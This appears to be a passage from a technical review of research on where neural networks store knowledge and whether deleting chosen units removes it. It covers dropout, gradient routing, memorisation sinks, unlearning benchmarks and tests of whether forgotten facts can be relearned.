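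In the first test, Lässig hid which of the ten output units stood for which digit, then calculated how similar each unit's incoming weights were to those of every other unit. A program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the units to find the one that best matched the average pattern from five reference networks. This identified 100% of the digits in ten test networks trained with dropout and 38% in ten trained without it. Guessing would give 10%. A second decoder, trained on hundreds of networks, identified about 75% with dropout and 25% without. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

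The second test concerned the input units, one for each pixel. The trained decoder estimated how far a pixel lay from the centre of the image, but not its exact position. Here dropout made the results worse. The decoder explained 84.4% of the variation in distance without dropout (R² = 0.844) and 69.5% with it. Lässig has no explanation for the reversal.

An ordinary probe reads activations from one network to find out what is in an *input*, whereas Lässig's decoders compared weights across many networks to find out what a *unit* stands for. In the first test, each output unit signalled one digit by design, so the code was local with or without dropout. The difference in accuracy shows that dropout made the similarities between digits more consistent from one network to the next. Lässig suggests this is because dropout encourages distributed representations in the hidden layers, but did not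 measure how widely those layers spread any feature.

A direct test with sparse probes looks practical because suitable language models already exist. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared small Pythia models trained with and without dropout, but examined only their output weights. Liu and colleagues later trained Pythia models at several dropout rates. If dropout spreads features thinly, one-unit probes should do worse on the models trained with it, and accuracy should rise more slowly as k increases. One-unit probes should do at least as well on those models if dropout instead creates specialised copies, and they should keep succeeding after researchers exclude more of the best units.

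## Experiments in which the location of knowledge is fixed during training

Ablation and probing results are hard to verify because nobody knows where a trained network stores a piece of knowledge. Researchers can only check one method against another, and two methods that agree may share the same error. To avoid this problem, researchers can choose the location in advance by letting only certain weights change while the network learns something new, then test whether a localisation method identifies those weights. If training confines dangerous knowledge to known units, a developer can also remove it by deleting them.

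### Scoring localisation methods against a known answer

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks, and the location of the knowledge is known in only one of them. For that one, they used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the hidden feed-forward units, and trained only the outgoing weights of those units until the model could recite the sentence. Each localisation method then selected a fixed share of the units in each layer, and they scored it by recall, the share of the trained units that it selected.

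The study compared five methods. One scores units by their activations. Zero-Out ablates each unit separately and measures how much worse the model recites the sentence. Integrated gradients estimates a unit's effect by adding up gradients as its activation rises from zero. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning. They learn a mask over all the units at once to find a small set that is enough for the model to recite the sentence.

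All five methods did far better than chance, and the two pruning methods did best. When 0.1% of the units held the sentence and Hard Concrete selected 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the correct units in three of the four models. A random selection would have found 0.5% of them. Most of the units Hard Concrete selected were still wrong, because it selected five times as many as held the sentence, so at most about one in five could be correct.

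The second benchmark uses text that the models had memorised during their original training. Its location is unknown, so Chang and colleagues deleted the 0.5% of units that a method named for one passage and measured the damage. The table gives the fall, in percentage points, in the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, for the target passage and for other memorised passages:

| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia-2.8B, target | Pythia-2.8B, others |
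|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The methods rank in much the same order on both benchmarks, which is some evidence that methods good at finding planted knowledge are also good at finding natural knowledge. But when the location of the knowledge is unknown, the damage that deletion does to other passages is hard to interpret, because the method may have selected the wrong units or the model may store several passages in the same units. Deleting the units for one postal address also hurt the model's memory of other addresses, which fits either explanation.

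Zero-Out is the most direct test of a unit's importance, but deleting the sets of units it picked did less damage than deleting those picked by the pruning methods. Chang and colleagues infer that the effect of deleting one unit does not reliably predict the effect of deleting many together. Redundancy and self-repair would each produce this result. Chang and colleagues also found that the memorised text was spread over many layers of GPT2-XL. Deleting the same number of units from a single layer erased much less of the target, except in the first layer, where it also badly damaged the other passages.

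Hard Concrete did less collateral damage in GPT2-XL, which was trained with dropout, than in Pythia, which was not. This difference is in the same direction as Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning results, but supports them only weakly, because integrated gradients shows no such advantage for GPT2-XL and the two models also differ in their training data.

### Personal data hidden in a random set of weights

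In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mix of ordinary text and text about 1,200 fictional people, including their email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the data well enough to use.

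Next they applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked whether the methods had changed the right weights. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which select parts of the network before editing them, scored 0.50. SimNPO, which trains the model against the forget set without choosing a location, scored between 0.51 and 0.52. OracleGrad, a reference method that is given the locations of the planted weights in advance, scored about 0.91.

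Knowing where the data was stored made it possible to remove it with less damage to general performance. In the larger model, SimNPO suppressed most of the personal data but lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues then briefly retrained the models on other people's details to see whether the removed ones would resurface. Models treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers, so a method can be robust without changing the weights that store the data.

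These near-chance scores are compatible with recall above 80% because the two benchmarks measure different things. Chang and colleagues tested whether methods could identify the units behind a single sentence, which was the last thing the model had learned. An unlearning method can suppress an answer anywhere between the stored knowledge and the output, so it does not need to find where the knowledge is stored. The planted weights were also scattered. About 15% of the eligible weights belonged to the forget set, spread at random over all the units, so a method that found the most important units but changed all their weights equally would still score about 0.5. The benchmark therefore shows that the methods do not reverse the particular changes that stored the data, which is a stricter standard than finding the right units.

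### Tying each example to its own units

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, asked whether a form of dropout could control where an image classifier memorises individual examples. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, which a network can learn only by memorising the image. They first took a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10 and zeroed its most important units one at a time until the prediction for a chosen image changed. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Memorisation was therefore concentrated in a few units, which were scattered over several layers.

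Their training method, *example-tied dropout*, has three steps:

1. Choose a share of the units in each layer that will be active for every image.
2. Assign each training image a fixed subset of the remaining units. Whenever that image appears, switch its subset on and the rest of the remaining units off.
3. After training, switch off all the units outside the always-active share.

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after step 3 | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
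|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The deletion removed almost all the memorised labels and slightly improved accuracy on new images. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell by up to nine percentage points, but most of the images the network then misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, and it had probably memorised those too.

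Ordinary dropout, by contrast, randomly chooses which units to drop at every training step. If it drops half of them, a unit that has helped to memorise an image is missing for half of that image's later appearances, so other units have to learn the image too. Between those appearances, the unit is trained on half of the other images, which can overwrite what it learned. Example-tied dropout avoids both effects because it uses the same units every time an image appears and does not use those units for most other images. Dropout can therefore spread a memory across many units or keep it in particular ones, depending on whether the units are chosen at random or fixed for each image.

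Maini and colleagues' comparison supports only part of this account. A network trained with ordinary dropout, at a setting of 0.4 (probably the share of units kept), still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels, so ordinary dropout at that rate doesn't prevent memorisation. But the network had no designated units to delete, so they tested it whole, and the result doesn't show where it stored the memorised labels. Counting the units needed to change a prediction in networks trained with and without ordinary dropout would be a simple way to find out.

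Later tests were less favourable to such methods. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested earlier strategies, including work by Maini and colleagues, on small language models and found a trade-off between speed and effectiveness in most of them.

### Controlling which units learn

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls what each unit learns without switching any units off. The network computes its output as normal, but when the error signal flows back, a mask that depends on the training example blocks it from reaching certain units.

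In a small demonstration, an autoencoder learned to compress images of MNIST digits into 32 values. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 values, and images of 5 to 9 only the other 16. A new decoder, trained to reconstruct all ten digits from the second 16 values alone, reproduced 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same blurred output for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a new decoder is a better check than deleting the first 16 values and running the original decoder, because a new decoder, like a new probe, could have used leftover information about 0 to 4 that the original decoder ignored.

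The method also worked in the residual stream, where nothing normally makes features line up with single coordinates. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let predictions of the word "California" train only one coordinate of the stream in the middle layers. That coordinate came to represent "California" and also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not routed those words. They call this *absorption*. Once the chosen units are useful for related inputs, they reduce the errors on those inputs, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

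Nobody can label all unwanted text correctly, so absorption is the main argument for confining knowledge instead of filtering that text out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues tested it by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, with stories that mention trees or forests as the forget set. They added extra units, steered learning from the forget set towards them, deleted them after training and then briefly trained the model normally to repair the damage. When only some of the forget set was labelled, this method removed more knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after retraining on 64 stories from the forget set. With complete labels, filtering withstood retraining better. The more data they steered towards the extra units, the worse the model performed on the stories it was meant to keep.

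Removal was less selective in their largest test, which used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was greater on the text they wanted to keep. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and for up to 20 steps on two virology documents. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The removal was therefore selective only after this further training, and two documents are a mild test of whether the model can relearn virology.

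### Stopping the other units from depending on the deleted ones

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found a likely reason for such damage. They tested a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated passages trained only a set of memorisation units and all other text trained only the general units. Even with every unit in place, the model performed worse than a normally trained one, because the general units learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorisation units made it worse still, and the harm grew as training went on. Since all the units were active during training, the general units had adjusted to the memorisation units (the co-adaptation that Hinton and colleagues invented dropout to prevent) without ever learning from the same text.

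To solve this problem, Ghosal and colleagues brought back dropout in its fixed form. They kept 70% of the hidden feed-forward units active for all text and set aside the other 30% as *memorisation sinks*. Each passage has an identifier that determines which 30% of the sinks are active when it appears, so two passages share about 9% of the sinks on average. The units that are always active learn from all text and start to memorise the repeated passages, but training on other text partly overwrites the memory before the next repetition. This interference affects the sinks less, so the memory builds up there.

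In a small test, 100 stories appeared 128 times each in the training data. An ordinary model's loss on these stories fell almost to zero. A model with sinks, once these were deleted, had about two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories, so a good deal of the memorised text was still stored in the general units. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. General performance was at least as good as that of a model trained on each story once.

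General ability fell more in smaller models. The method also depends on recognising repeated passages. It tolerated errors in 10% of the identifiers, but with errors in 50% it no longer isolated the memories well. Ghosal and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate extraction, which they left to future work.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, combined gradient masking with a fixed form of dropout. They reserve a few attention heads and hidden units in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and treat the training text in three ways:

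- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other units learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The first experiment tested whether Spanish could be removed from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units per layer reserved for Spanish. Leakage was defined as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same level of Spanish, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text the tested model had read. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but had only as much Spanish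 after deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

Unlabelled Spanish text also changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did, which is direct evidence for absorption. The leakage rate fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues consider this encouraging for larger models, but they also gave the larger models more text, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean that less Spanish leaked in total.

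A more realistic test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the method left the model worse at biology than filtering the training data did, whether the filter removed only the biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method also slightly reduced general ability, by an amount equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute (the paper's introduction gives 6%).

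The model relearned biology slowly. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data, to match an unfiltered model. The model trained with the stricter filter needed the same amount, and the one with the weaker filter needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then lost it through RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 13 million. The model's slightly lower general ability may partly explain the slow relearning, since its later progress matched that of a weakly filtered model whose training had stopped early.

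### From planted to naturally learned knowledge

These experiments show that a network can keep knowledge in units chosen by researchers, but not that it would store the knowledge in so few places without that restriction. Boglioni and colleagues found that models that could use any weight memorised clearly more personal data than models restricted to 5% of the weights per group. They accept that storage in an ordinary model may not be very local.

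Planted knowledge may also be unusually easy to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models in the normal way on two kinds of repeated text, ordinary stories and stories with random strings of tokens attached, and then tried to delete the units that had memorised each kind. Removing the random strings harmed the model less than removing the ordinary stories. Memorising an ordinary story probably reuses the units that handle ordinary language, and the researchers proved for a simplified network that training is biased towards this kind of reuse. An isolated fact written into a finished model, or a wrong label on a photograph, has less in common with the model's other knowledge. High scores on such material therefore probably overstate how well the same method would work on, say, a model's knowledge of chemistry.

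The networks were also small. Boglioni and colleagues confined fictional personal data to chosen weights in a model with 7 billion parameters, but the largest model from which researchers removed knowledge by deleting units reserved during training had 1.7 billion, and they tested its memory of particular stories. The biology model was several times smaller. Shilov and colleagues judged it too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so they measured only how well it predicted text. A higher loss on biology articles is a reasonable proxy for lost knowledge, but it doesn't show which questions a much larger model could still answer.

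## Tests of whether removing chosen units removes knowledge

A developer can reserve units for unwanted knowledge only before training begins. In an existing model, the developer has to find the knowledge, remove it and check that it is gone. The usual standard, given in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), is that the edited model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model just for this comparison is too expensive, so researchers use cheaper measures. But a model can do well on most of these and still contain the knowledge.

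### What a sound test measures

A sound test measures more than the loss on the forget and retain sets. The model should also fail on rephrased questions, because the removal may have affected only its answers to the original wording. When retrained on the removed knowledge, the model should learn it no faster than a model that never had it. Researchers should compare each result with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen units, because any large deletion does some damage.

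Suppose a method deletes the highest-scoring units of the bed detector one at a time, until the network stops reporting beds in the photographs of the forget set. Drawings of beds serve as the rephrased questions:

| Storage | Units deleted | Sum for a photograph of a bed | Beds in drawings | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One unit | That unit | 0 | Missed | Slow, because a new detector has to form |
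| (b) Ten weak units | Six of them | 0.4 | Missed | Fast, because the other four need only a 25% increase |
| (c) Two copies, the second in use only for drawings | The first copy | 0 | Detected | Fast, because the second copy needs only a new connection |
| (d) One unit and a backup that supplies 0.4 | The main unit | 0.4 | Missed | Fast, because the backup needs only a 25% increase |

The last two rows differ slightly from the original cases because they assume that the second copy or the backup is too weak, or too poorly connected, to produce the answer by itself. The network therefore passes the forget test but fails the relearning test. If either were fully effective, the network would still detect beds after the first deletion and would fail the forget test. Partial redundancy is probably the more common situation, because self-repair in language models is usually partial.

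However, fast relearning does not prove that a copy survived. Even in (a), earlier layers may still detect pillows and headboards, and a new bed unit could form from those features after a few examples. A relearning test therefore needs a baseline, such as a model trained without the forget set.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used this baseline for models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic. Models treated with standard unlearning methods relearned quickly. The study then trained a randomly initialised model to imitate each unlearned one. The new model behaved in the same way but relearned much more slowly, so the difference in speed must come from what remained in the weights.

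Other attempts to draw out the knowledge can miss such remnants. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried four methods, including altered prompts and examples placed in the prompt, on an unlearned model with 6 billion parameters. None of them recovered the knowledge, but retraining did.

Unlearning methods are also hard to compare if their models differ in accuracy on the forget set before retraining. If retraining raises one model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and another's from 45% to 60%, the first has gained more, but both end up equally accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handled this by saving each model at many stages of unlearning and comparing versions with nearly the same forget-set accuracy. Its own method, which targets the minor components of a model's activations (directions in which they vary little), still reduced how much the model relearned.

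### Pruned concepts return to other units

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether models relearn a concept after units are deleted. They fine-tuned three small language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the units by how much their average activation differed between place names and other words, much as Antverg and Belinkov had done, then deleted the top-ranked half and retrained the models on the same task.

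The table gives the F1 score for all kinds of names, which combines missed names and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model:

| Model and deleted units | Before | After deletion | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name units | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name units | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random units | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

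In DistilGPT2, deleting random units did over four times as much damage as deleting the place-name units. The ranking therefore did not pick out the units that the model relied on most. In DistilBERT, deleting the place-name units lowered the F1 score by about 95% for place names and 96% overall, so the damage was not specific to place names.

Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept returned. Before the deletion, the DistilBERT units most strongly associated with place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were concentrated two layers earlier. Units that took up the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. One unit that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus", becoming more polysemantic. However, their measure of association ranks units against each other, so some units will rank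 highest regardless of what the model has relearned.

These results show that a model can relearn a concept with half its units missing, but they don't show that the remaining units still stored it. The retraining data included labelled place names, and recovery in two passes is not especially fast, since the original fine-tuning took only three passes through the same data. A better test would retrain the model without showing it the answers it is supposed to have forgotten.

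### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test using a strict definition of removal. If a model is supposed to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the answer counts as removed only if nobody could work out from the weights which year the model had originally learned.

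One approximate test of whether unlearning removes knowledge used facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Researchers made a model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing one date doesn't help with another, so retraining wouldn't improve accuracy on the remaining facts if the model had lost them. If accuracy on those facts rises, the model must still have held them.

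The study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One raised the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on other text, one disrupted the model's activations on forget-set text, and one trained the model on wrong answers. Each method's strength was set so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. For knowledge learned in pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

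This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Measured above the guessing level, that is 82% of the original knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one test it cut accuracy on other material to 25%, and the forgotten dates still came back.

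Facts added by fine-tuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays for invented people and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy, close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays could reach. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. This is another reason to suspect that tests on facts added by fine-tuning overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

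They also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the forget set still fell to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

The test works only for facts that reveal nothing about one another. A skill such as coding is hard to divide into parts like that, so the test does not suit the coding experiments of Pochinkov and Schoots. It could also miss facts that are suppressed in many separate places, because undoing the suppression of one fact might not affect the others. None of the three methods deletes chosen units, so the 88% figure does not show how well deletion would work.

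*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar pattern with five training-based methods and offered an explanation. Unlearning usually changed units' negative influences on the answer much more than their positive ones. This suggests that training mostly added influences that suppress the answer and left its original source in place. Retraining on 10% or 30% of the forget set restored much of the knowledge in the rest of the set.

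### Edits work away from the traced location

If unlearning often leaves stored knowledge intact, targeting the place where it is stored should help. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this for *causal tracing*, a widely used way to locate facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. If restoring a layer's activations brings the probability back, that layer presumably stores the fact.

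One study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It then used ROME, an editing method that changes the outgoing weights of one feed-forward layer, to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect.

Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

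Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for methods whose success varied more between layers. Across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing the fact without replacing it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

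Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer could override information from others. Causal tracing may still correctly show where the fact is. The experiment measured the model's answers after an edit, and an override can change an answer without removing anything. Tracing also identified groups of layers, so the study doesn't show whether choosing particular units within a layer would matter.

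### Training the right units and random ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested localisation at the level of hidden feed-forward units. They made two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors (the forget set). Three localisation methods each chose the 10% of units most relevant to the forget set, and unlearning could change only the outgoing weights of those units. As a control, the researchers applied the same unlearning to a random 10% of units.

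Each result's score reflects how completely a model forgot and how much it retained over the whole course of unlearning, and higher is better. In the larger model, random units scored 0.529 and the three localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In the smaller model, random units scored 0.582 and the localisation methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

The localisation methods might simply have chosen the wrong units, so a second experiment fixed the right ones in advance. The researchers trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set by changing only a random 10% of the units. Afterwards they applied unlearning either to those units or to a different random 10%:

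| Unlearning method | 8B model, right units | 8B model, other units | 7B model, right units | 7B model, other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the forget set | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Treat the answers as bad examples | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Prefer "I don't know" to the answers | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Disrupt the activations | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

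Using the right units made no detectable difference on this measure or on a second one, with every p-value above 0.3. The averages in the table differ by at most 0.007, while the choice of unlearning method changes the score by up to 0.2. In a further test on the 8B model, Lee and colleagues trained the chosen units to make each feed-forward layer's output match that of the model that had never learned the forget set. Training the wrong units produced about as close a match as training the right ones.

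This doesn't mean that deleting random units would work just as well, because deletion can remove only what the units already contribute, while training can make almost any large group of units suppress the facts. The two versions may also have lost different information, since the scores measure only how readily a model produces the answers. If training the wrong units suppressed the facts without removing them, retraining might bring them back quickly.

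Boglioni and colleagues' resurfacing attack doesn't establish whether targeting the right location matters for removal. The method that was given the location of the data also used a different training objective from its competitors, and the comparison didn't include a version that applied the same objective to random weights. Lee and colleagues included the random control but didn't test relearning. A relearning test with that control would show whether location matters for removal even when it doesn't matter for the model's answers.

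### Where choosing the location has helped

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, provide the best evidence for localisation. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, and that it is better to target the components that first retrieve the fact. An edit that breaks only the last step leaves the fact in earlier layers, and a differently worded question may still reach it by another route.

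The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. To find the layers that look up these facts, they trained linear probes at every layer and selected the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained the same number of weights in locations chosen by causal tracing or at random, and also trained the whole model.

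On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often after edits at the lookup stage than after edits at any other location tested. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits at the lookup stage, and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. With only three sports, some recovered answers could have been guesses, but guessing does not explain the difference.

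Probing supported the same conclusion. Probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but did so much less often after edits at the lookup stage. This evidence is weaker because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the layers for the lookup-stage edits.

The advantage did not appear when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, and most choices of location did about equally well. On a broader set of facts, edits at the lookup stage did better on rephrased questions, but the relearning test did not distinguish the methods because none of the models relearned the facts. The locations tested were whole feed-forward layers, not single units. In a variant that set individual weights to zero instead of retraining them, the lookup stage was still the better target when every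 method removed the same number of weights.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, since causal tracing performed poorly in both studies. The difference from Lee and colleagues' results may come from the tests, because the lookup stage's advantages were clearest on reworded questions and in relearning. It may also come from the kind of facts used. Knowledge of real athletes came from pretraining and passes through the model's usual lookup process, while knowledge of the invented authors had been confined to randomly chosen units.

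*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) gives more direct support for the view that ablation can delete knowledge. It identified hundreds of weight vectors in two language models, each encoding a specific concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. The benchmark includes only concepts for which such a vector could be found, so it cannot show how many other concepts a model stores this way.

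Another argument for unit-targeted methods is that they take little time and compute. Selective pruning requires only recorded activations and no further training, and a developer can apply it in minutes to a model that would take weeks to retrain. It can also be a first step before other methods. The time saved matters less if the model then needs long retraining to repair the damage.

### Blocking a skill without removing it

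*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) compared selective pruning with two methods that leave the weights unchanged. The goal was to remove a model's skill at mathematics while keeping its skill at Python coding, and the reverse. The four models tested ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters.

Their first method, Neuron Adjust, estimates the average and spread of each unit's input to the activation function on the forget set and on the retain set. While the model runs, the method usually moves a value that looks more typical of the forget set to the other side of the retain-set average. Suppose a unit averages 2 on mathematics (the forget set) and 0 on code (the retain set), with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the mathematics average, so the method changes it to −1, one standard deviation below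 the code average. It does so with a probability of 98%, because 3 is much more typical of mathematics than of code.

The second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the hidden units of a layer together. It records their activations on the forget set and draws a box around them, extending a set number of standard deviations from the average in every dimension. If the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the model stops and returns a fixed message that the question is not valid. In one model's last layer, a box extending 15 standard deviations from the average contained nearly all the mathematics questions and no coding questions.

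Key Space Detection gave the best results. On most tasks, it reduced performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust also worked for mathematics and code, but using it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic clearly damaged performance in other languages. Setting up either method on an 8-billion-parameter model took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

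Selective pruning removed mathematics while preserving code. It failed completely when used to remove code while preserving mathematics, and the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their units. Li and colleagues suggest that the two skills share units. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, however, 0.01% is about 46 hidden units, and losing so few would not normally destroy all of a model's abilities. The deletions may have hit a super weight, a single parameter whose removal can leave a model unable to produce coherent text. If so, the failure is weak evidence about how the models store code.

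Key Space Detection is better at telling the skills apart because it uses the pattern across thousands of units, much as a linear probe does. But it removes nothing from the model, so anyone who can run the model without the check gets the full skill back without relearning. It would do very well on the forget and retain sets, which is a good reason not to judge removal by those two measures alone. Blocking the skill may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

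### Whether dropout changes relearning

No published test appears to have compared relearning in models trained with and without dropout. Comparing existing studies would not isolate the effect of dropout, because their methods also differ. Lo and colleagues deleted units from GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, and retrained it on the full task. Deeb and Roger used other unlearning methods on Llama 3, which was probably trained without dropout, and kept the facts they tested out of the retraining data.

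The nearest relevant result comes from *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), which applied the same unlearning methods to CIFAR-10 image classifiers saved before and after *grokking*. In grokking, a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. With one method, the classifiers saved after grokking scored 8 to 9 percentage points higher on test images and 6 to 8 points lower on the images they were meant to forget. The way a network is trained can therefore affect how cleanly it unlearns. But the later classifiers were also more accurate before unlearning, and these figures do not measure relearning.

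The Pythia models that Liu and colleagues trained could be used to test relearning directly, as well as probing. The models would need to know a set of independent facts equally well at the start. Researchers would delete the highest-scoring units for those facts until every model had the same loss on the forget set, then retrain on some of the facts and test the others. If dropout creates extra copies of each fact, models trained with it should recover more of the facts left out of retraining, unless the scoring method found every copy. If dropout concentrates each fact in a few specialised units, they should recover fewer.
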